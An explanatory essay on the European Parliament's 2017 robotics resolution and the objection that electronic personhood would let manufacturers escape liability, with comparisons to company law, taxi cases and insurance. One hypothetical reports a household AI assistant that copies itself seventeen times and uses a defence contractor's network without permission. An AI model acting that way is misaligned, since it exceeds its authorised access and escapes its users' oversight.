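# Critics of electronic personhood: the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution and the liability-shield objection

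## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017?

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status under which a robot would itself owe compensation for damage. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament, the European Union's elected assembly, put the idea on the political agenda by asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study it as one of several ways to handle accidents involving robots. Critics answered that the status would let the people who build and profit from machines escape liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made that argument at length in a 2017 article, and the signatories of a 2018 open letter made it to the Commission.

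The request addresses a practical problem. Suppose a care robot changes how it lifts patients as it gains experience, and it breaks a woman's hip. To get compensation, she must find a person whom the law makes liable. The nursing home used the robot as the manual prescribed, the manufacturer delivered a machine that worked, and no programmer wrote the movement that hurt her. Each can plausibly blame the others or the robot, but she cannot sue the robot, and it has no money.

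### Legal persons and liability

A legal person is anything the law treats as having its own rights or duties, including human beings and companies. Suppose three investors put €50,000 into a delivery company. The company owns the vans, signs the leases and employs the drivers, and when one of its vans injures a pedestrian, she sues the company. If a court awards her €400,000 and the company has no insurance and only €150,000 in assets, she is left €250,000 short. The investors lose their €50,000 but keep their houses, because limited liability means that the people behind a legal person can lose only what they put into it. Courts make exceptions. For instance, if the owners used the company to commit fraud, a judge may disregard the company and make them pay personally, which lawyers call veil piercing.

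Whether the pedestrian wins at all depends on a separate rule. In an ordinary negligence claim, she has to show that someone was careless. Under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, she would need to show only that she was hurt and that the van caused it.

Legal personality is a set of rights and duties, and lawmakers can grant some of them without the rest. A company, for example, can own land and go to court but cannot vote or marry. Legal personality does not require consciousness, which companies lack, nor does it imply moral standing, meaning a claim to good treatment for one's own sake. A proposal to make robots legal persons therefore need not rest on any view about robot minds, and the European Parliament's proposal did not. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the Parliament's resolution, defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them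 out without external control, and adds that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature".

### Why Parliament thought existing rules might fail

The European Parliament gave its reasons for acting in the recitals, the "whereas" clauses that come before the numbered paragraphs. Recitals AB to AI start from the idea that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be treated as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner, user or operator (the person who controls the risk of running a system and benefits from running it). Existing rules hold a person liable if the victim can trace the robot's act to that person and the person could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience will sometimes behave in ways that nobody could foresee. Parliament concluded that when a robot makes an autonomous decision, the traditional rules will not identify who must pay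 for the damage.

Members did not think product liability law closed the gap. A 1985 EU directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but the injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Members read the directive as covering only manufacturing defects in robots, and the care robot in the example may have had no defect when it left the factory and developed its dangerous behaviour later. They saw a similar problem in contract law, where machines choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude agreements.

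The recitals give good reason to think that fault rules and the defect test may leave some victims without a remedy, but much less reason to think that the remedy has to be a new kind of legal person. Parliament conceded in Recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on foresight. A rule that made the nursing home strictly liable would give the injured woman a defendant, however the robot acquired its habit. Members only raised the question of whether to create a new legal category.

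The Commission was unenthusiastic from the start. In the plenary debate, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Commissioner Carlos Moedas replied that EU legislation applying to robots already existed, and cited the rules on machinery, general product safety, medical devices and civil aviation. But those are mostly safety rules, which govern what a company may sell or fly. They mostly do not settle who compensates the victim when a machine that passed every check hurts someone.

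### What the resolution asked for

The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The Commission may decline if it gives its reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The resolution was such a request and created no law.

Electronic persons were a minor part of the European Parliament's request. The Parliament asked for a directive that would follow the recommendations in an annex, which included an obligatory insurance scheme and a fund to pay victims where no insurance cover exists. The annex does not mention electronic persons. They appear in paragraph 59, where members asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of its future law, and listed six examples.

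Option (a) is compulsory insurance, which producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to buy, much as car owners do. Option (b) is a compensation fund. Under (c), the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user could have limited liability if they paid into such a fund or jointly took out insurance. Option (d) is to decide whether to have one fund for all smart autonomous robots or one for each category, and whether contributors would pay a single fee when the robot goes on the market or make regular payments over its lifetime. Under (e), each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund in a public EU register, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage.

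Option (f), which became famous, would give robots a legal status of their own "in the long run". The most advanced could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members added that the status might apply wherever robots take autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently. They defined a "smart robot" as a machine that gains autonomy through sensors or data exchange, adapts its behaviour and has at least a minor physical body. A program with no body would seem to fall outside this definition, although members wrote of robots and AI together elsewhere in the text.

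Option (f) does not release anyone else from liability. Lawmakers could add the robot to the list of possible defendants, alongside its manufacturer and operator, or put the robot in their place. Parliament did not choose between these designs. Option (c) explicitly includes limited liability for manufacturers, and it does not require an electronic person. This option is easy to overlook, though anyone worried about a liability shield might have been expected to start there. An online summary of the resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, lists compulsory insurance, the compensation fund and electronic persons among the options but leaves out (c), (d) and (e).

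Two earlier paragraphs limit what these options could mean. In paragraph 56, the European Parliament placed responsibility with human beings rather than the robot, "at least at the present stage". Members voted separately on those last words and kept them, deliberately leaving the principle open to later change. Under paragraph 52, except in cases of property damage, the future law should not restrict the type or extent of damages a victim can recover, or the forms of compensation, merely because a non-human agent caused the harm.

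It is not entirely clear how paragraph 52 fits with limited liability. A fire started by warehouse robots might destroy €5 million worth of goods and badly burn a worker. If the manufacturers' liability stops at a €2 million fund they have built up, the owner of the goods loses €3 million. The worker should be better off, since paragraph 52 protects claims for bodily injury. But it forbids only limits based on the "sole grounds" that a non-human agent did the damage, and a manufacturer's lawyer could argue that the limit in option (c) is based on the payment into the fund. The mention of property damage in option (e) suggests that members had only property claims in mind when they considered caps, but they did not write that restriction into option (c).

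### From the draft to the adopted text

The rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament, was Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group. The Legal Affairs Committee had set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, and Delvaux's draft is dated 31 May 2016. In its explanatory statement, she gave her aim as transparency and legal certainty for producers and consumers across the EU, which required clear rules on responsibility for what robots do and "eventually" on their legal status (Delvaux, 2016, *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*). In an online question session reported in L24's *Seminar on robotics*, she said members were calling for regulation because robots were already on the market.

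Delvaux's draft went much further than the text Parliament adopted nine months later. It proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. The adopted text omits the rights and keeps only the responsibility to pay. It also adds the phrase "in the long run", inserts "possibly" before the clause on wider uses of the status, and omits a passing reference to the day, "if ever", when robots become self-aware.

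Members also changed what the draft said about the responsibility of the people around the robot, and these changes matter more to the liability-shield objection than the loss of the rights. Delvaux had written that the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, the lower the responsibility of other parties should be. She had also called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. Together, these passages come close to replacing human liability with the robot's own, because the people behind the robot become less liable as it becomes more capable. In the adopted paragraph 56, members reversed the principle, so that more autonomy and longer training mean more responsibility for the robot's trainer. They also deleted the reference to a machine's partial or entire responsibility. The critics' fear therefore applies much more to the draft than to the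 resolution.

Some amendments did not help victims. The draft made strict liability the rule for damage by smart robots. The adopted text left the Commission to decide, after an in-depth evaluation, between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences. Under Delvaux's draft of the limited-liability option, the fund's limits would have capped only property claims. Parliament kept the option but dropped this safeguard, which is why the option's scope is now open to argument.

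The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 12 January 2017, as European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* records, and the full Parliament passed it on 16 February by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's online summary gives a different count of 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. However, the Polish edition of the official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), lists 451 to 138 as the result of a separate vote, which kept the word "strictly" in the recital about who could be liable for a robot's acts.

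Two identical amendments to delete option (f), on electronic persons, narrowly failed that day. One came from a group of at least 38 members and the other from the Eurosceptic EFDD group. The European Parliament's minutes record 285 votes for, 313 against and 20 abstentions, so the amendments would have passed if fifteen opponents had switched sides. Members rejected, by 328 votes to 286, a call for a broad debate on new models of employment and on the tax and welfare systems, including the possible introduction of a basic income. Delvaux tweeted afterwards that she was disappointed in a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017).

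One less noticed deletion affects whether an electronic person could ever pay a victim. In Delvaux's version of option (b), the compensation fund would have covered uninsured damage and also taken in investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services, so a robot's earnings could have helped pay its debts. Parliament cut the second purpose but left the sentence incomplete, so the adopted option (b) says the fund would "not only" compensate uninsured victims, with no "but also" to follow. Since the text no longer mentions the robot's income or its rights, an electronic person would have a duty to pay but no stated means of paying. The funds and insurance in the other options could supply the money, but members presented those as separate possibilities and did not make them a condition of the status.

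## How could an electronic person shield the people behind it?

A duty to pay does little for an injured person if nobody can enforce it. Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Diamantis and Grant based their 2017 article on that point. They called the resolution cautious and non-committal but worried about how people would use electronic personhood once it existed.

### What a new legal person is for

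Their argument starts from the claim that legal personality is a kind of fiction. A legal system can confer it on anything when this suits the system's ends, so nothing in the nature of law rules out electronic persons. But personality can be granted in parts, so lawmakers who want electronic persons have to specify which rights and duties those persons would have.

The paper also argues that legal rights and duties may have no effect in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, but that right would be useless if the constitution did not also let anyone in Ecuador go to court on nature's behalf. In 2011, private citizens used that power to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Duties can fail in the same way. The International Court of Justice advised in the late 1940s that the United Nations could bring legal claims, but more than half a century passed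 before it was clear that the UN was responsible for its own breaches. When the paper was written, there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

On this view, lawmakers should judge a new legal person by whether it serves the three purposes of the legal system. The law should further the material interests of the persons it recognises, enforce moral rights and obligations that are weighty enough, and favour human beings when their moral rights conflict with equally weighty moral rights of other entities. The paper admits that this preference is speciesism, but calls it mild because it only breaks ties.

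Electronic persons do badly on this test. The paper sees no moral need to recognise existing robots, so the case has to rest on material interests. It expects that robots would have rights against people, who would struggle to enforce robots' duties in return. It describes two kinds of abuse: people hiding behind a robot, and robots with nobody behind them to find.

### Hiding behind a legal person

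Their main example of people hiding behind a legal person is the International Tin Council, an organisation of states with separate legal personality. In their account, the member states used it to try to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts while the scheme looked sound, then became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not sue it in an English court, and a judgment would have been useless anyway because the Council could not have paid it. The creditors turned to the member states for the money.

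On 26 October 1989, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the creditors' claims. The creditors had made their contracts with the Council, and the judges found no principle of English law that made its member governments liable for its debts. They also saw no plausible evidence of such a rule in international law. The creditors had no recourse unless the governments chose to pay as a diplomatic gesture.

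In 1926, by contrast, an arbitral tribunal looked behind a legal person. Britain had brought a claim against the United States for Cayuga Indians living in Canada. The Cayuga tribe was a legal person in New York but not under international law, which the tribunal had to apply, so the arbitrators dealt with the individual members instead. They could do this because, unlike the judges in the Tin Council case, they had jurisdiction under a treaty that required them to apply equity, meaning general principles of fairness.

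Neither case closely matches a robot accident. The Cayuga arbitrators looked past a legal person to help the people behind it, whereas a robot's victim would want a court to make the people behind the robot pay. The Tin Council's creditors had chosen to deal with it and could have asked the member states for guarantees first. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would have had no such chance, so her position is worse. But the two cases do support the narrower point that if lawmakers create a new type of legal person without saying when courts may look behind it, judges may refuse to invent the rule.

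Lawmakers could write the rule themselves. The authors expect this to be of limited help, because judges use veil piercing cautiously even where the law provides for it. They cite the American scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, who wrote that veil piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

The New York taxi trade is a closer parallel than the tin market because many of the victims were strangers in the street. A cab ran down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. The cab belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton allegedly held shares. Each company had two cabs, and each cab apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. Walkovszky sued Carlton personally, alleging that the companies were one business because they shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

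In *Walkovsky v Carlton*, Fuld (1966) wrote for five of the seven judges on the state's highest court and found no valid claim against Carlton in the complaint. He held that a court could not disregard a company merely because its assets and compulsory insurance were too small to pay the victim. If it could, he reasoned, the thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company would be personally liable too. He thought the legislature should raise the compulsory insurance if it was inadequate. Judge Keating dissented and would have held the shareholders liable, because he thought they had deliberately given the companies too little capital and drained off the income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen.

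Carlton's victory was incomplete because Fuld left open a claim against the whole group of companies and allowed Walkovszky to amend his complaint. The New York Court of Appeals accepted the amended complaint in *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), but Walkovszky still had to prove his allegations at trial.

Arrangements like Carlton's were already common. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co*, a New York trial judge (Street, 1958) described a family that had spread 300 cabs over 150 companies. One of the cabs had hit a woman and fractured her pelvis. The owners' representatives offered her $3,500 and explained that the cab's company had only a $5,000 bond and two cabs worth $2,300 each. She could therefore collect at most $9,600, while all the family's cabs at that price were worth about $690,000. Each cab also had a licence worth about $17,000, which accident victims could not seize.

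The city's 8,424 fleet cabs belonged to 380 companies in 1937. By 1958, there were 6,816 cabs and 2,120 companies, so the average fleet had shrunk from 22 cabs to about three. Street accepted that some owners wanted to save tax but thought most mainly wanted to avoid paying damages. Bryson and her co-authors simply assume that people would exploit electronic persons in this way, and the taxi figures give that assumption some support.

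### Robots with nobody behind them

Veil piercing helps a victim only if a court can identify a person behind the robot. A company has shareholders and managers, but a robot might run for years after anyone last gave it instructions. The victim would then have to seek compensation from the robot itself, which would need money and someone to represent it in court. Lawmakers could require its manufacturer to make an initial deposit, but once that money is gone, the robot is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what a court awards.

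When people cannot pay, courts can hold them to account in other ways, including jail. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing responsibility for AI systems, repeats the worry that an AI cannot go to jail and may own nothing beyond what its creators gave it. In a 2018 blog post, Bryson went further, arguing that no penalty a court can impose will matter to an AI system. In her view, the law keeps order mainly by deterring people, and programmers cannot give a machine a person's aversion to losing social status or years of a short life. She wrote that corporate personality works only to the extent that the people who control a company suffer when it does wrong.

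That argument is open to dispute. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can respond to the law without fearing prison. If it pursues goals that require money and computing power, a penalty that takes these away makes breaking the law less attractive, whether or not the system feels anything. They have built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. This is a reasonable answer about deterrence, but it assumes that the system has something to lose, and a robot's account may be empty.

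Other writers think ownerless machines are a reason to create legal persons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an AI agent with no identifiable owner to a ship, which can do immense damage while its owners are far away and hard to hold to account. The paper argues that maritime law solved this problem by treating the ship as a legal person, and that lawmakers could require certain AI systems to register as legal persons too.

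*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) instead treats a suit against a ship or its cargo as a way to deal with property whose owners are absent or unknown, and denies that it gives the ship any legal standing. On either reading, such a suit works because a ship is valuable and a court can seize it. A copy of a program may have almost no resale value, so registration would help a victim only if it came with money.

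Ownerlessness is also a weaker objection to electronic persons than it first appears, because a machine that nobody directs is a problem for victims under existing law too, and somebody must have switched it on. Bryson argued in 2018 that whoever chooses to let a system operate autonomously should pay the fine or go to jail. She also wanted secure records of how developers built and trained the system, and logs of its decisions, so that courts would have evidence against the people responsible. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual, which the 2017 article quotes, similarly places the legal duties in an attack on the person who uses an autonomous weapon. An electronic person makes matters worse only if its existence lets the human responsible escape punishment or liability.

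### A thousand copies

The 2017 article barely discusses copying. Its conclusion warns that people would exploit "such a readily-manufacturable legal lacuna", meaning a gap in the law that anyone could produce on demand, but doesn't elaborate. *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (Bryson, 2026) argues explicitly that anything "manufacturable and quickly replicable" would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. Arbel and colleagues develop the idea furthest, arguing that starting a new copy of an AI model is millions of times easier than manufacturing a corporate identity.

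Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a system that controls factory boilers. Each copy is a separate electronic person with a €50,000 fund, and nobody can sue the developer. Each copy has a 1% chance of causing an accident in a given year, and an accident costs €2 million. The developer could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending €5,000 per copy that year.

The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the expected damage by 0.5% of €2 million, or €10,000 per copy, which is twice what it costs. But the victims of an accident can collect at most €50,000, so the expected payment from each fund falls by only 0.5% of €50,000, or €250. A developer that cares only about money will not spend €5,000 to save €250, even if it has to refill the funds itself. The public then suffers about ten accidents a year instead of five, and the funds pay €500,000 of the €20 million in damage.

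Together the funds hold €50 million, enough to pay for 25 accidents in full. The victims are underpaid because each can claim against only one fund, just as the woman in New York could claim against only two of the family's 300 cabs. If a single company had owned all the copies and the €50 million, it would have had to pay the full €2 million for each accident, and the precaution would have been a good investment.

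Under option (e) of the resolution, each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund. That suits a care robot, which has one body, better than it suits software. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and the copies consult systems from other companies. Three months later, federal agents arrive because one or more of the systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them made the decision.

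Giving every copy its own registration number would fill the register with programs that ran for a few minutes, and a victim would still have to find out which one had harmed her. If all copies shared a number, systems that do different jobs for different people would be registered as one. It is also unclear whether a system should keep its number after updates, which may eventually replace its software, instructions and memories. Parliament's definition of a smart robot avoids some of these problems by requiring a physical body, but this excludes the systems that are easiest to copy.

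Arbel and colleagues propose registering an "algorithmic corporation" instead, which AI systems would run and identifiable human beings would own. It could hold property and go to court. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, so copies of the AI systems could come and go much as a company's employees do. A victim could trace its acts to the owners, whose names would be public.

This would solve much of the identification problem but not remove the shield. The corporation would keep the owners' other property out of the AI's reach, and the owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. It seems that victims of other accidents could recover only what the corporation has. Unless lawmakers prevented it, an owner could also copy the taxi owners by setting up a thousand such corporations.

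### Does the robot's liability replace the developer's?

The boiler example holds only if nobody can sue the developer. If victims could make the developer pay in full, it would expect to save €10,000 per copy by taking the precaution, and so would take it. An electronic person therefore shields the people behind it only if its liability replaces theirs. If lawmakers instead make the robot liable alongside them, the victim keeps every claim she had and can also claim from a €50,000 fund.

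Paragraph 59 left both designs open, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant do not discuss the difference. Their comparison with companies may explain why, since a company's liability normally replaces that of its shareholders. But even in company law, people who cause harm remain liable for their own actions. Walkovszky also sued the cab driver, whose liability for his own negligence did not depend on who owned the cab. Similarly, a developer who carelessly released a dangerous system would remain liable unless the law on electronic persons provided otherwise.

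A weaker form of the objection still holds, because an extra defendant gives everyone else somebody to blame. When a passenger sued Air Canada over wrong advice from its website chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls the argument predictable and warns that companies will try to limit their liability in this way more often as people attribute more independence to software. Air Canada lost, but its argument would have been harder to dismiss if a law had made its chatbot a person. Lawmakers might also see less need to make developers strictly liable if victims already had a defendant, even one with only €50,000.

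### Should synthetic entities never be persons?

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant end with a much broader recommendation, that purely synthetic intelligent entities should "never become persons, either in law or fact". Their reasoning does not support a permanent ban, because it rests on a comparison of costs and benefits whose result could change. They concede that the benefits could in theory justify the costs, and that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots accountable.

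They can conclude "never" only by assuming that AI systems will not have moral interests weighty enough to change the result. The article gives some reason to think this of existing robots, since there is no agreed test for moral rights and no wide agreement that robots consistently pass any plausible one. For future systems, the authors argue mainly that nobody has to build machines with such interests, and that lawmakers could ban them or confine them to small-scale work. But somebody might build one anyway. The authors' second purpose, enforcing sufficiently weighty moral rights, would then count in favour of recognising it. Their preference for human beings would matter only where equally weighty rights conflicted. Bryson now relies on a stronger premise, that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, but her short post does not argue for it.

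Alexander and colleagues, by contrast, argue for treating some future AI systems as persons rather than all of them as objects, provided that those systems are advanced and distinct enough to count as individuals. They distinguish companies, which exist as persons only because the law creates them, from human beings, whom the law recognises as persons because of what they are. Their main concern is the coherence of the law. They expect courts to produce convoluted and conflicting rulings if people try to marry their companion robots, leave them an inheritance or emancipate them while the law still classes the robots as objects.

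It might be hard to count a system as an individual if its developer can copy it a thousand times overnight. Even if some future AI deserved recognition for its own sake, that would not be a reason to create an electronic person whose only function is to pay damages from a €50,000 fund.

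## Would compulsory funds or insurance answer the objection?

If the problem with an electronic person is that it has no money, lawmakers could require someone to provide it. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission set up with independent members, argued in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that this would either leave victims undercompensated or make no difference. The group accepted that a legal person could in theory have duties and no rights, but pointed out that it could pay damages only if it had assets.

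The experts' example is a fully autonomous car that is liable for accidents instead of its operator. Victims receive compensation only if someone buys insurance for the car or gives it assets, and the experts ask who would do either. If the assets are too small, the car's legal personality caps liability, and victims will try to recover the rest from the person who benefits from the car. If the assets are large enough to pay what existing liability and insurance rules would provide, making the car a person is "a mere formality".

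### How much money is enough?

For the thousand boiler controllers, each with its own fund, the €5,000 precaution cuts the yearly chance of a €2 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. This saves the developer roughly 0.5% of what the fund can pay out, so the precaution is worth its cost to the developer only if each fund holds at least €1 million.

An accident victim would still receive only half of her €2 million loss. Each copy would need a €2 million fund to pay her in full. A cheaper precaution would lower the first threshold but not this one, which depends only on the damage. Fully funding all the copies would tie up €2 billion, although accidents would cost only about €10 million a year once the developer took the precaution.

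Insurance avoids most of this waste because the copies will not normally all have accidents in the same year. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, compares a robot's fund to the minimum capital that some companies must have, and thinks compulsory insurance would be more efficient (Wagner, 2018, *Robot Liability*). If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, full cover for a boiler controller would cost €20,000 a year without the precaution and €10,000 with it. A developer that pays the premiums would spend €5,000 on the precaution to save €10,000.

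This works only if the insurer charges riskier developers more. If every developer pays the same premium, the precaution saves a developer nothing, and the developer has even less reason to take it than with the €50,000 fund. Parliament's option (d) included a single payment when a robot goes on the market, which could not rise if the robot later proved dangerous. An insurer could learn much more about the risk from claims on a thousand copies of a robot than from claims on one household's robot. With a thousand copies, it would expect about ten accidents a year from a careless developer and five from a careful one.

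Copies also share faults, so a bad software update might cause accidents at all thousand boilers at once. The insurer would then owe €2 billion after collecting €10 million or €20 million in premiums. It would probably insist on capping its payout, and victims would bear any losses above the cap if the developer were not liable for them.

Compulsory insurance can answer much of the liability-shield objection, up to the limit of the policy. But lawmakers could require the developer or operator to buy the same policy, as they do with car owners, without creating electronic persons. The Expert Group favoured mandatory insurance where harm is likely to be frequent or severe and the operator probably could not pay. It saw compensation funds as a backstop for people who have a valid claim but cannot collect.

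The experts' benchmark is what victims receive under existing law, which may be less than full payment. If a robot's operator is a small, uninsured firm with few assets, even a modest fund held by the robot would improve the victim's position, provided she could still sue the operator. Their dilemma therefore applies to a robot that replaces the existing defendants, but does not show that an additional, well-funded defendant would be useless.

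### What could a funded robot add?

The most careful defence of electronic personhood appears in Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Bertolini, a private law scholar in Pisa, regards machines as products and rejects any legal personality based on their nature. He argues that they do not fear sanctions or value their own existence, so destroying one as a punishment would hurt only its owner.

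But he thinks personality could be useful as a legal technique, as it is for companies. He criticises the Expert Group for rejecting it for all technologies at once. He wants lawmakers to examine one class of applications at a time and ask how the rules would affect incentives and the distribution of risk, how many parties need to cooperate, and how the market works.

Bertolini's main argument concerns a victim who does not know whom to sue. A designer, a software supplier, a data provider, an owner and a user may all have contributed to what a machine did. He suggests that lawmakers could create a single entity in which some or all of these parties take part. The victim would claim against that entity, which would carry insurance, and the parties would divide the cost among themselves, for example by cutting the profits of whoever supplied the faulty part.

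The firms that contribute to a robot could form an ordinary company to share liability, but they might not want to. The maker of a microprocessor has little reason to share the liabilities of the firm that writes the software. A law could require them to do so. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that electronic personhood would be a mere formality, because even if the amount of money stays the same, the victim may get it sooner and with less litigation.

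Bertolini's second argument is that a separate pool of assets would let a machine keep some of its earnings to pay later claims, which would restore something like the income Parliament removed from Delvaux's compensation fund. His third argument is that registration would reveal who has a financial interest in the machine. He gives the example of high-frequency trading programs, which place huge numbers of orders in fractions of a second and may worsen a market crash by selling aggressively. If each program were an electronic person, a public register could identify the people behind it.

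Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argue more boldly on the European Law Blog that personality would increase liability. Under the rules Parliament was then proposing, someone harmed by an AI system might face a developer, a deployer and a user in different parts of the world, linked by contracts she could not untangle without expensive help. A "digital person" would give her one identifiable defendant close to home. It would also be flexible, since tax law, employment law and criminal law could each treat it in its own way, as they do with companies.

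However, they do not explain where the digital person would get its money. They also concede that personality could help people deflect liability in some cases, perhaps including self-driving cars and military operations, and that lawmakers should perhaps rule it out in those cases. This is a large concession because the liability-shield objection is mainly about people who never agreed to deal with the manufacturer, such as strangers injured by self-driving cars.

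Giving the victim a single claim does not require a new legal person either. The Expert Group proposed a rule for firms that jointly provide parts of one system, such as a robot and the online service that guides it. If the victim shows that at least one part caused her injury but cannot show which, she could recover the whole amount from any of the firms, and they would divide it between them. Bertolini recognises that this resembles his own proposal. The alternative he usually prefers is to make the party best able to manage a risk strictly liable for it. He considers such tools preferable for most existing applications, and perhaps all of them, so he is mostly arguing that electronic persons should not be ruled out for good.

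Wagner specifies more precisely when compulsory funds or insurance would help. Today, he argues, manufacturers sell robots as closed bundles of hardware and software, and they alone decide how their fleets behave. The manufacturer may therefore be the only party able to prevent accidents, and an electronic person would shield it from liability and remove its incentive to be careful. But if users could combine hardware and software from different suppliers, or change the safety features, Wagner thinks it would be unacceptable to make the victim find out which component failed. The robot's insurer should compensate the victim and then pursue the responsible party at the insurer's own risk.

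In *Robot, Inc*, Wagner (2019) expects AI to blur the line between goods and services and to unsettle the division of responsibility between the suppliers and users of machines. Software agents may already fit his exception better than cars do. In the household example from Arbel and colleagues, systems from several companies worked together on one internet connection, and no single manufacturer controlled the result. Even there, insurance would provide most of the protection for victims. Lawmakers could require a policy for each installation and let victims claim directly from the insurer, without making the software a person.

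### Abuse and liability caps

Bertolini also replies to the fear that people would hide behind electronic persons. He argues that people can abuse any legal rule, and that rejecting rules for that reason would leave few in place. Legislators can provide penalties in advance, and courts can deal with the abuses that legislators miss, as they can with companies by piercing the corporate veil.

He cites *Walkovsky v Carlton*, the New York taxi case, as authority for veil piercing. Under the judgment, courts will disregard a company when necessary "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity". But Carlton won at that stage of the case, and the judgment is a poor precedent for someone whose only complaint is that a robot's fund was too small.

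His other, stronger remedy is for cases where veil piercing might be difficult. The law could require a bond, money set aside in advance, equal to the highest reasonable estimate of the damages the entity might owe. For a boiler controller that might cause one accident, the bond would be €2 million, which would pay the victim in full. Such a bond would remove the shield, but it would be expensive, and it brings back the Expert Group's second possibility, in which personality adds little except a convenient defendant.

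Bertolini does not think every victim must be able to recover all their losses. He points out that international conventions already cap liability for nuclear accidents and for damage that foreign aircraft cause to people on the ground. A cap can make a risk insurable, and without one, companies might not offer services that would benefit society.

The comparison supports liability caps more than it supports electronic personhood. Under the 1952 Rome Convention, a person on the ground has to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something falling from it, caused the damage. The claim is against the aircraft's operator, whose liability is limited in exchange for this lighter burden of proof. Lawmakers could do the same for robots by making their operators strictly liable up to a fixed sum.

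Wagner argues that if there are good reasons to limit what manufacturers and users owe, lawmakers should debate the limit and impose it directly, rather than let it be "buried in the concept of an ePerson". The uncompensated losses can be large. If each boiler controller had €1 million of cover priced according to risk, and the developer took the precaution, the five accidents expected each year would still leave victims €5 million short. A parliament might accept that loss for the sake of a useful technology, but it should do so knowingly.

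### Can a company already run without people?

Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business, already lets software own property, make contracts and go to court. This challenges the objection's assumption that refusing to create electronic persons keeps machines from becoming legal persons.

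*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps that would leave software in control of a company with no members. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member (owner). She gives it an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She transfers the software and any equipment to the company. Then she leaves, and the company continues without members. It would still have to obey the law and could still be sued, so it might keep a lawyer on retainer.

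The last step is the controversial one. According to Bayern, Scherer (2018) replies in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company without members is no longer an LLC. Scherer also expects courts to reject an outcome so far from legislators' intent. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC survive for a while without members. Virginia law even allows an LLC to begin without members.

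Bayern is probably right that the definition does not settle the matter. But a law that allows a temporary vacancy does not necessarily allow a permanent one, and New York sets a default time limit for finding a new member. His reading seems stronger in Virginia, which has no such limit. He needs only one favourable state, because the others generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that chartered it.

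Bayern also describes ways around the problem. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Or she could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. These companies would formally have members, but none who could control the software. Bayern reads Scherer as accepting that such arrangements would work in practice.

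Others object to the result more than to the legal reasoning. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that Bayern demonstrated the technique, but Bayern describes LoPucki's reaction as "honest horror". Some legislators may be more welcoming, since Reyes (2021) reports that several US states were considering changing their business law to accommodate autonomous businesses.

If Bayern is right, the developer of the boiler controllers could put each copy in its own LLC with €50,000 and then withdraw, without any new law on electronic persons. It might not need Bayern's technique, since Bertolini notes that manufacturers often create a separate company for a new product and so already have the protection that critics fear robots would provide. The developer could still be liable for its own carelessness, as it normally could be if each copy were an electronic person.

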